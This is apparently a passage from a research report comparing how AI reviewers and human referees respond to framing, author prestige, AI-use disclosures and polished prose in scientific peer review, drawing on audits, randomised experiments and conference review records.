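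One audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), found no effect from author affiliation when it tested two openly available models on 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 without author names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's averages were just as close together.

This null result is weaker than it looks. The obscure universities were fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about them. More importantly, the models barely distinguished good papers from bad. When they read only the text, their average scores ran from 7.0 to 7.2 for every group of papers, while human averages ran from 3.4 for clear rejects to 6.8 for clear accepts. They also caught only 12.1% of the errors Alharbi planted when their instructions didn't tell them to cross-check. A reviewer that gives nearly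 every paper a 7 will look unbiased on almost any test. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3 VL gave similarly high scores in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit and still preferred confident wording.

The strength of the cue probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. A university's name moves scores a little, and an explicit description of a strong or weak record moves them more. Comparing the studies is risky because they used different models and papers, but *Justice in Judgment* supports this explanation within a single study. Authors with 100 publications at top venues beat authors with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare.

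### Disclosing the use of AI

Statements about AI use allow a cleaner audit because researchers can replace one paragraph and leave the rest of the paper unchanged. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* with 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, which requires such a statement. They wrote up to nine versions of the statement for each paper, ranging from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers.

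Disclosing ordinary AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change average ratings, which differed from those under the "no AI" statement by between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a ten-point scale. A large penalty is unlikely, since no 95% confidence interval reached more than 0.21 points below the "no AI" rating.

One statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. In response, Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.19 when they gave a rating without writing a review. Three other language models showed no significant penalty. When the statement said AI had done all the work, every reviewer rated the paper lower, by 0.22 to 4.12 points. The largest drop came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its penalty shrank to 0.51 when it had to write a review before giving a rating. Writing a review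 first did not reduce every model's penalty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.42 without a review and 0.47 with one.

Leysen and colleagues also show that the average shift in ratings is a poor guide to how decisions change. Their sixth reviewer, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating instead of text. They simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers on Jev's ratings alone, then disclosed the AI agent in one accepted paper at a time. When the conference used Jev's most likely rating, which fell by 0.11 points on average, disclosure led to the rejection of 13 percentage points more of the accepted papers than a repeat review did. When it used the probability-weighted average, which fell by 0.44 points, the difference was 77 percentage points. The weighted averages are packed closely together near the cut-off, so even a modest drop pushes most papers below it.

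### The objection that framing is informative

A defender of AI reviewers could say that a good reviewer should respond to framing. Authors know more about their experiments than their readers do, so if they write that a method "may improve" accuracy, perhaps they have seen it fail. Hedged claims may well rest on weaker evidence on average, and famous laboratories may well produce better papers. If so, a reviewer who considers these cues is using evidence, and it would be wrong to call the result a bias.

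For wording, the objection has some force, because it is hard to change how confident a claim sounds without changing the claim. Li and colleagues' software checked that citations, equations, code and similar elements survived the rewriting. The rewriters had instructions to preserve the findings, but they could change captions, tables and the presentation of results, and did not have to keep the exact meaning of each sentence. The weaker evidence framing also puts less emphasis on how a method compares with its rivals, so a reader of that version may learn less about the comparison. This makes the largest effect in the audit one of the hardest to attribute to framing alone.

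Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked their rewrites more thoroughly, but not conclusively. Their measure of similarity in meaning gave the cautious versions 0.998 out of 1, even though these contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals, so it evidently can't detect whether a claim has become weaker. A separate measure of factual consistency gave the confident versions 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters raised the cautious score to 0.935, so some of the difference remained. The researchers also print rewrites of passages from their own paper. The original says that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, and the confident version says that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a statement of fact.

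The objection explains less well which ratings moved. If a cautious rewrite makes a weaker claim, the same experiments should support it at least as well as they support the stronger one. A reviewer could reasonably find the paper less important, but not less sound. Yet Li and colleagues found gaps in soundness as well as in contribution, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues found more favourable comments about the methodology of confident versions. These differences are defensible only if the reviewer took the hedges as a sign of private doubts about the experiments. That may be a sensible guess about an ordinary paper, but it was wrong here, because an LLM had added the hedges.

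Prestige audits use identical manuscripts. *Prestige over merit* argues that the affiliation therefore carries no information about the work, so any response to it is bias. That inference is hasty, because the AI reviewer isn't told that it is in an experiment, and if it can't verify everything in a paper, the authors' record might be useful evidence about the rest. Human area chairs may reason in the same way, according to *Bias at the Borderline* (2026).

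The model's assumptions about prestige may be wrong. *Prestige over merit* used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to generate 8,000 CVs for its fictitious authors. GPT-4.1 nano gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. Even if affiliation helps predict a paper's quality, a model with such a distorted picture of academic careers is unlikely to give it the right weight. Conferences that hide authors' names have in any case decided that referees should not use this information, however accurate it is.

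Leysen and colleagues answer the objection differently for AI-use statements. They accept that a reviewer might have reason to doubt experiments run by an AI agent, but argue that the reviewer should then examine the code and data more closely. Their AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking either. This criticism is fair, although a referee without access to the code may have to rely on a general impression.

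The audits show that AI reviewers' scores depend on more than the research. Showing that this dependence is a mistake would require measuring how well the same cues predict real flaws, for instance whether hedged results fail to replicate more often than boldly stated ones. Hedging may also be becoming less informative, because it is a useful cue only if it reflects what the authors believe, and a growing number of authors let an LLM edit their prose.

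## Experiments on unaided referees, and studies that put the same contrast to people and machines

Audits of AI reviewers measure *b* in the joint-shift formula, the AI's framing effect, but not *a*, the unaided referee's own framing effect. The referee can dilute the AI's effect only if their own is smaller or in the opposite direction, unless the AI review changes how they read the paper.

With the earlier values of *b* = 0.5 and a reliance weight of 0.3, the joint shift is 0.08 if the referee distrusts bold wording and takes off 0.1 points. If the referee is easily impressed and adds 0.7 points, the joint shift is 0.64, which is larger than the 0.5 from the AI reviewer alone.

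Researchers know much less about the biases of human referees than about those of AI reviewers, because people are harder to test. A referee who has read one version of a paper remembers it when reading another, so experimenters give the versions to different referees. Those referees often disagree even about an identical paper, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference between their reviews comes from the change to the paper.

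### Author prestige

Most experiments on human referees vary what the referees know about the authors, which can be done without changing the paper. In *single-blind* review, referees know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who the referees are. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows who the other is.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared single-blind and double-blind review at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the referees into a single-blind and a double-blind group, and assigned each of 500 papers to two referees from each group. Using the double-blind scores as a measure of each paper's quality, they estimated how much the authors' fame and affiliations raised the odds of a positive score from a single-blind referee. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, an author at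 a top-50 university by 1.58, and an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. By this estimate, having an author at one of those companies raised the odds as much as an improvement of 0.92 standard deviations in the paper's quality.

These multipliers may be too high. Referees bid for the papers they wanted to review, and single-blind referees favoured papers from top universities and companies, so some may have reviewed papers they already expected to like. The measure of quality is also rough, because it averages the scores of two double-blind referees, and those scores had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write somewhat better papers, some of the quality that this average misses would look like an effect of fame. On the other hand, single-blind referees saw authors' names only on the reviewing website and not on the manuscripts, which Tomkins and colleagues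 think may have weakened the effect.

*Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021) found similar evidence at a larger conference, ICLR, which switched to double-blind review in 2018. Across 5,027 submissions, the scores of the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide, because other things about the conference could have changed in the same years.

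Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. In the three most informative conditions, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Referees in these conditions submitted 313 reports. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's.

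Referees who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions. Both ratings should depend on the manuscript alone. Checking whether the data support the conclusions is part of a referee's job, so the defence that an author's record is useful evidence is weak here.

The effect looks large next to those in the AI audits. If we score the four possible recommendations from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), the average rises from about 1.5 under Inoua's name to 2.6 under Smith's, more than a third of the scale's range. The largest prestige effect in the audits was about a tenth of its scale. The comparison is rough because it compares one finance paper with a hundred machine-learning papers, and because Smith has a Nobel prize, which few researchers do.

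Huber and colleagues also found that the author's name affects who agrees to review. When the invitation named the author, 38.5% of those who replied accepted for Smith and 28.5% for Inoua. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper judged it more leniently than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. Their leniency offset part of the penalty for being unknown, and the remaining difference from anonymous review was not statistically significant. An experiment on joint review could have the same selection problem if referees learn about the AI review before they decide whether to take part.

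A university's name seems to matter much less than a laureate's. For *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate an abstract attributed to authors at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, the average differences were close to zero, and the 99% confidence intervals excluded any difference larger than 0.28 points. Rating an abstract for a survey is less demanding than refereeing a paper, and the team accepts that the effect could be larger when reviewers have more at stake. But Rebecca Blank's earlier trial with 1,498 real submissions to the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, also found no significant difference for authors at top or bottom institutions.

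Human and AI reviewers therefore show a similar pattern, in which a university's name affects judgements little or not at all and a personal reputation affects them more. The university effect at the web-search conference fits this pattern less well. But referees there also saw the authors' names, so some of that effect may come from well-known people who did not meet the experiment's definition of fame, which required at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the same conference.

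This evidence gives conferences no good reason to rely on referees to remove an AI reviewer's prestige effect. Referees may be more biased than the AI when the authors are very famous.

### Polished prose and positive results

*Writing Matters*, by Feld, Lines and Ross, is the closest human counterpart to the audits of wording. Editors improved the language of papers by PhD students, and thirty economists then judged five papers in their original form and the edited versions of five others. According to the results quoted in a Marginal Revolution blog post, also titled *Writing Matters* (2022), the economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. The gains were largest for papers that had been badly written.

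The economists spent less than eight minutes on each paper, according to Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024). That is more like an editor deciding which submissions to send out for review than a referee checking a proof. With more time, a referee might see past clumsy prose or might get more annoyed by it.

Polishing raises AI reviewers' scores by a broadly similar amount. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. After it had polished 40% of the text, an AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 on a ten-point scale. An LLM's polishing isn't the same as an editor's, and the two studies used papers from different fields, but the results give no sign that people are less susceptible to polishing than AI reviewers.

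*Emerging trends in peer review* cites two experiments, by Mahoney and by Emerson and colleagues, in which reviewers preferred papers with positive results to papers with negative or mixed ones, although the methods were identical. This preference isn't itself a framing effect, because the papers reported different findings, but it gives authors a reason to make a mixed result look positive, a practice medical researchers call *spin*. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* explains that when a treatment fails on its main outcome, cancer researchers can spin the trial by emphasising secondary outcomes or particular groups of patients.

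Spin resembles the evidence framing that influenced AI reviewers most in the rhetoric audit, since both emphasise favourable comparisons. Spin is most dangerous for clinicians who read only the abstract. A referee can look up the main outcome in the full paper, so spin may mislead a careful referee less than a hurried reader.

None of these experiments tests confident wording, the cue that the audits measured most thoroughly. No known experiment has given referees confident and cautious versions of the same full paper, so we don't know even the sign of *a* for this cue. Referees who have read hundreds of overconfident abstracts might discount confident wording, or they might take it as a sign of competence, as AI reviewers seem to.

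### How firmly referees hold to a score

The reliance weight depends partly on how referees treat a score they already have. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether referees anchor on their own first score. They invented a paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure, and recruited 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, to review it. Half saw the working animation, which showed a large improvement over the baseline. The other half saw only its first frame, in which the improvement was negligible.

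After these participants had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. Blaming the software was a good choice, because a referee might reasonably hold an author's mistake against the paper even after the author had corrected it. If the participants did not anchor, their revised scores should match those of people who had seen the animation from the start.

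The two groups' final scores were close. The average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.04 in the other group. The rating for the paper's evidence rose from 1.91 to 2.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.35 in the other group. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring.

The result for the overall score is too imprecise to count as evidence that referees don't anchor. Scores varied more than the researchers had expected when they chose the sample size. The variances they report give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7 for the remaining gap of 0.13. The frozen figure had lowered the overall score by only about 0.5, so the trial can't exclude substantial anchoring. The evidence rating is more informative, because the frozen figure lowered it more clearly and the revision removed the whole difference.

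Anchoring on one's own score also differs from anchoring on a machine's. The participants in this trial knew why they had given their first score, so they could tell which of their reasons depended on the broken figure. A referee can't do this with an AI reviewer's score. The participants also learned exactly what had been wrong and saw the correct version, whereas a skewed AI review comes with no correction. And they had read the paper before they had any score to anchor on, while referees in joint review sometimes see the AI's score first.

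Experiments on how referees respond to other people's opinions are closer to joint review. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues cite one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. They also cite a large randomised trial at ICML that looked for herding in referees' discussions and found none. Referees evidently move towards outside opinions in some settings, but neither experiment used a machine's opinion.

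Referees and area chairs may also give an AI review too much weight because it is long. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with unnecessary text, raising the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then showed either the original or the padded version to people who had not seen the review before (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023). The padded versions received higher ratings although they contained the same information (*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, 2025).

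An LLM can easily produce a long review, so long reviews could raise the reliance weight without improving accuracy. However, the participants rated the quality of the reviews and did not use them to score a paper. Someone could admire a thorough-looking review and still disagree with its verdict.

### The same texts in front of people and AI reviewers

A few studies avoid the need to compare separate experiments by giving the same texts to people and to AI reviewers.

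Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, had physicists and LLMs judge the same research proposals. For each of eight projects, a researcher in the field wrote a one-page plan, and three LLMs from 2025 each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four physicists and two newer LLMs then scored all 32 plans on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them.

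| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.51 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 | +0.88 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 | +0.94 |

People and AI reviewers agreed on the average quality of the human-written plans but not of the AI-written ones. Both AI reviewers gave their highest average score to the plans that ChatGPT had written, so they did not favour their own company's model.

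Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues call the difference a pro-AI bias. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because the plans differed in substance as well as style and nobody knows which would have produced the best research. The AI reviewers' preference was strongest for clarity and for the planning of resources and tools, at more than a point, and was about 0.6 to 0.75 points for the suitability of the methods and for feasibility. The AI-written plans tended to have tidy phases and exhaustive lists of tools, and the scoring guide rewarded clear structure and precise lists, so an AI reviewer that followed the guide literally would give such plans high marks. The physicists could also notice that some tools were irrelevant and some timelines unrealistic.

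The physicists' apparent neutrality is uncertain too. They preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight projects and the AI-written ones in the other three, while both AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans in all eight. With so few projects, the study could easily have missed a preference of a few tenths of a point in either direction among the physicists. The physicists also had to guess who wrote each plan before scoring it, and they were right about three-quarters of the time. If they marked down plans they thought an AI had written, this could have cancelled out a liking for the AI's style. The AI reviewers identified the author every time, but an OpenAI model that rated the plans before guessing showed the same preference as the others.

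*LLM-REVal* makes a similar comparison with full papers. Its researchers collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had an LLM write a paper on the same keywords as each. The AI reviewer scored the LLM's paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human's in 26%. The researchers also asked people which paper was better in the 15 pairs with the largest score differences. They chose the human's paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM's in 33.3%.

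The contrast between those percentages is weaker evidence than it seems. Two people judged each pair, giving 17 votes to 10 with three ties, and 27 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose the pairs in which the AI reviewer had most strongly favoured one side, where it was most likely to be wrong. Of the 13 judges, six had never reviewed a paper and three had co-written the study. In the study's favour, the researchers removed the figures from the human-written papers to disguise their origin, which probably made those papers look worse.

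There was also a good reason to prefer the human-written papers, since the LLM had saved time by predicting its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The judges weren't told which papers an LLM had written, but they may have noticed that something was wrong with the evidence. If so, they were better at judging science, which isn't the same as being less sensitive to framing. *LLM-REVal*'s polishing test would have been a much cleaner comparison because it was meant to leave the content unchanged, but only AI reviewers scored the polished papers.

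AI-written text is therefore the only cue on which people seem less biased than AI reviewers. If we take the physics figures at face value, the physicists' bias (*a*) is about zero and the AI reviewers' bias (*b*) is about 0.9. With a reliance weight of 0.3 and no change in how referees read, joint review would favour AI-written plans by 0.27 points, much less than the AI reviewers alone but more than the physicists alone.

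For polished prose, *a* and *b* seem similar, so an AI review should leave the joint shift roughly unchanged. For a famous name, *a* may be larger, in which case an AI review could reduce the bias even if the AI reviewer also sees the name. For confident wording, only *b* is known. The same is true of disclosures of AI use, because Leysen and colleagues tested only AI reviewers. For these last two cues, we can't yet predict whether adding a referee would shrink or enlarge the AI reviewer's framing effect.

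## Conference records: how AI-assisted reviews differ from human and fully AI-written ones

Some conferences publish their reviews, which lets researchers study joint review in practice. One referee of a paper may have worked alone and another with a chatbot, and researchers can have an LLM review the same paper on its own. If referees correct the LLM's errors, AI-assisted reviews should resemble those of unaided referees more than those of the LLM.

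These records contain only one version of each paper, so they can't show a framing effect. They do show how referees deal with a different fault of AI reviewers, their generosity towards weak papers. This is the closest that evidence from real conferences comes to showing that referees reduce an AI reviewer's bias.

### Inferring AI use from the words of a review

Referees rarely say that they used an LLM, so researchers infer it from the text. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean use a method based on word frequencies, since LLMs use some words much more often than people do. The method starts with two lists of frequencies, one from human-written computer science abstracts and one from LLM paraphrases of the same abstracts. It then treats each review as a mixture of the two kinds of text, and finds the LLM share, α, that maximises

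sum over sentences of log[(1 − α) × P(sentence) + α × Q(sentence)]

P is the probability of the sentence under the human frequencies, and Q is its probability under the LLM's. A review counts as AI-assisted if α is above 0.15. By this measure, 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted, up from 15.5% a year earlier.

The method detects wording and cannot show how much the AI influenced the referee. A referee who formed every judgement alone and then asked ChatGPT to polish the review may be classed as AI-assisted, while one who put a chatbot's verdict into their own words may be classed as unaided. Both errors make the two groups look more alike than they would if referees were sorted by the AI's influence on them. The reference frequencies also come from abstracts, whose vocabulary differs from that of reviews, and from older OpenAI models, so the method may miss text from other companies'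 models.

Baumann and colleagues labelled ICLR 2026 reviews with a commercial classifier, Pangram, and checked it against authors' complaints. They found 58 cases in which authors accused a referee of submitting an AI-generated review. Pangram had labelled 50 of these reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. This suggests that Pangram catches most obvious cases, but authors don't complain about AI text they fail to notice, so the check is little help in estimating how many AI-written reviews the classifier misses.

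Self-selection is a bigger problem than detector error. Referees choose whether to use an LLM, and those who are short of time or unsure of the topic may be more likely to use one and also more generous with their scores. Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between referees. Controlling for both requires a trial that assigns AI help at random.

Baumann and colleagues cite an early study with this limitation, *The AI Review Lottery* by Russo Latona and colleagues (2024), which examined reviews from ICLR 2024. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores, and papers near the acceptance threshold were more likely to be accepted if they received one. We would expect the second result from any generous review of a borderline paper, whatever caused the generosity.

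### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

Sharma, Joachims and Dean analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They applied the same detector to the papers, and the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025 suggested that AI-assisted referees were especially kind to AI-assisted papers. ("Human" here means that the detector found little sign of AI.)

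| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted papers apparently gained 0.38 points more than human-written papers did from having an AI-assisted referee, and this gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for research area. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher for human-written papers and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted ones. This reduced the gap to 0.10 points, with only weak evidence that it was above zero (p = 0.058).

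Paper quality explains most of the drop. The researchers set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. For papers that the set-aside referee had rated 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. For better papers, there was almost no gap. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and only 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited more often from leniency towards weak papers in general.

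This explanation is convincing for most of the apparent favouritism, but the study doesn't rule out a smaller real effect. When the researchers repeated the same-paper comparison within each quality group, they found no significant favouritism, but the groups contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers. The looser comparison across papers still showed extra leniency of about half a point for papers of middling quality. The researchers also found no significant favouritism among accepted ICLR papers, but this is weak support for the explanation because conferences accept papers with high ratings, which leaves less room for reviews to differ.

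One of their own results also fits the explanation poorly. At NeurIPS 2025, where the public records consist mostly of accepted papers, AI-assisted papers gained an extra 0.18 points on a six-point scale from AI-assisted reviews (p = 0.031). Leniency towards weak papers can't readily explain that gain. The main text describes the NeurIPS results as null, and one significant result among several tests could easily be chance.

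### What a referee adds to the LLM's score

Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers on its own. It gave almost every paper a rating between 6 and 7, regardless of how human referees had rated it, so a conference that used only these ratings would struggle to decide which papers to reject. Its ratings averaged 1.62 points above those in human reviews for human-written papers and 2.25 points above for AI-assisted papers.

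Real AI-assisted reviews distinguished much better between strong and weak papers than GPT-4o's reviews did. Their extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers was also roughly 85% smaller, at 0.096 points compared with 0.625 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o may not have favoured AI-assisted papers at all, so this figure shouldn't be read as an 85% reduction in favouritism. A reviewer who gave every paper a 6 would treat all papers identically. Yet going by the averages in the table, that reviewer would score human papers 0.88 points higher than human referees did, and AI-assisted papers 1.85 points higher. The difference is 0.97 points, which is larger than GPT-4o's. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o was lenient in general and not especially lenient to AI-assisted papers.

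The reduction in general leniency is more informative. For human-written papers, AI-assisted reviews were 0.244 points more generous than human ones, while GPT-4o's were 1.623 points more generous. If an AI-assisted rating is a weighted average of the referee's own rating and one like GPT-4o's, the AI's rating received an average weight of 0.244/1.623, or about 0.15. This report's estimate assumes that referees used models as lenient as GPT-4o and that those who used them were no more generous to begin with. Even if the average is right, every referee might give the AI a little weight, or about one in seven might copy its rating while the rest use it only to polish their prose.

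A weight of 0.15 would add little to the referee's own framing bias. With the earlier invented framing effects of 0.2 points for an unaided referee and 0.5 for an AI reviewer, the joint shift would be 0.245 points.

But referees may correct an AI reviewer's leniency without correcting the effect of framing on its scores. They know that their conference rejects most papers, so they can tell that a 7 for a weak paper is too high. Suppose an AI reviewer gives the bold version of a paper 7.0 and the plain version 6.5, and a referee who knows that AI reviewers are generous takes 1.5 points off whichever score they see. The scores become 5.5 and 5.0, which removes the leniency but leaves the half-point framing effect. If the referee also stretches the AI's narrow range of scores to separate good papers from bad, the framing effect grows.

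The conference records fit both accounts, because they don't include the chatbot's suggested score or a second version of the paper. They are reasonable evidence that referees don't just submit the rating an LLM gives them, but poor evidence that a referee would notice a bias that varies with the wording of the abstract.

### Area chairs' summaries

Area chairs write metareviews, which summarize the reviews and make a recommendation. Sharma, Joachims and Dean detected AI assistance in 49% of metareviews at ICLR 2025, a far higher share than in the reviews themselves. Among papers in the same research area with the same average rating and level of disagreement between referees, those with an AI-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. If a paper without one had a 50% chance of acceptance, a similar paper with one would have about a 55% chance.

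Given the reviews of 230 papers, GPT-4o recommended accepting 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. It was much harsher than the area chairs, which counts against the idea that LLMs had persuaded them to be lenient. Its recommendations also agreed less often with AI-assisted metareviews (69%) than with human ones (77%). We would expect the opposite if area chairs were copying similar advice.

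AI-assisted area chairs were therefore more lenient than both unaided area chairs and the LLM. A weighted average of the two judgements would fall between them, so averaging can't explain the difference. AI help may have changed how area chairs read the reviews, but the researchers suggest two other explanations. Area chairs may use LLMs mainly to write up acceptances, which are easier to summarise, and write rejections themselves, in which case the decision affects whether they use AI. Lenient area chairs may also use LLMs more.

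Similar explanations could apply to referees. Someone who already likes a paper may let a chatbot write the praise, while someone who has found a serious flaw may want to explain it personally. If so, comparing AI-assisted reviews with human ones would overstate how much the LLM makes reviews more generous.

### Different criteria and shared opinions

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that the ICLR 2026 reviews Pangram had labelled as AI-generated gave scores a full point higher on average. This is a much larger difference than Sharma, Joachims and Dean found for earlier years, likely in part because Pangram's label picks out reviews written almost entirely by AI, whereas the 0.15 threshold also includes reviews that AI only lightly edited.

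The AI-written reviews focused less on clarity, relevance and impact, and more on reproducibility, scalability and practical application. The emphasis may vary by field. In an analysis of 10,389 reviews, the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* found that those with signs of AI use focused more on theory and less on data, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026).

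A review that says little about clarity can still be subject to framing effects, because a paper's wording can change how reviewers judge its other qualities. In the rhetoric audit, wording changed the soundness ratings.

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

The second number is low, but so was the correlation between two human referees of the same papers, at 0.14. An AI reviewer's score predicted a referee's score about as well as another referee's score did. Referees' scores are so noisy that even a perfect measure of whatever they agree on would have a correlation of only about 0.37 with a single referee's score.

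The high agreement between the two models is more worrying. If AI reviewers and referees responded to the same qualities and differed only in random error, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.26 between an AI score and a human one. The observed correlation was 0.15, which suggests that both models reward some qualities that referees do not. These could include confident wording and rewriting by an LLM, which Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers favor. But with only 60 papers, the difference could be due to chance.

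The AI reviews also used similar wording. One question, beginning "how does the method handle", turned up in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In a sample of real ICLR reviews labelled as fully AI-generated, no phrase appeared in more than 0.8%. The AI reviews that referees submit therefore seem much less repetitive than those from a single model with a single prompt, perhaps because referees use different models and instructions. Reviews that share fewer phrases may still share errors, which would make a panel's agreement misleading.

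Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predict decisions. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Across 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one review of each kind, AUC was 0.822 for human reviews and 0.710 for AI-generated ones.

Part of this advantage comes from averaging, since most papers had more human reviews than AI-generated ones. Among papers with at least two of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.798 for human reviews against 0.751 for AI-generated ones. Final decisions also don't show which reviews were right, because area chairs base them partly on these same scores and may discount a review that looks AI-generated even if it is accurate. The average of all the reviews predicted decisions best, at 0.884, which could mean either that the AI-generated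 reviews added information or that area chairs had read them.

### Reviews that experts prefer

If human scores are this noisy, agreement with them is a poor test of a review, but researchers can instead ask experts to judge its quality. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from AI reviewers with access to the papers' supplementary files and code.

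The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated referee and 36.2% for the worst-rated. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated referee.

However, the AI reviewers were correct less often. GPT-5.2 was right in 86.2% of its criticisms and the best referee in 92.3%. The AI reviewers commonly said something was missing when the paper contained it. Scientists complained even more often that they didn't know what was normal in a field, as when GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that CERN keeps internal. But the AI reviewers also inspected code that referees seldom had time to open.

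The comparison may make the AI reviewers look better than they are, because they could list at most five criticisms, while referees could list as many as they liked. A reviewer who has to pick five will leave out the trivial ones. The AI reviewers also repeated one another more than the referees did, with about 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers making the same point, compared with about 3% for two referees.

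King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with a higher standard of human review. They used 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on colleagues' drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5, as judge, rated the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors, who judged ten of the pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

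Critics doubt that the judges could recognise a good review. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), Heng Li objects that an LLM may favour another LLM's way of thinking, and that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can't assess a review's scientific depth. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, suspects that the judges preferred the AI reviews for their form rather than their substance, and complains that the study has no test to separate the two. That complaint doesn't apply to the version of 28 October 2026, in which King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked claims against the manuscripts. Li's objection about the editors still applies, and ten pairs is a small sample.

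Other comparisons of human and AI reviews are mixed. King and Worthington cite two studies. In the first, which covered 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the second, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Li cites a study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

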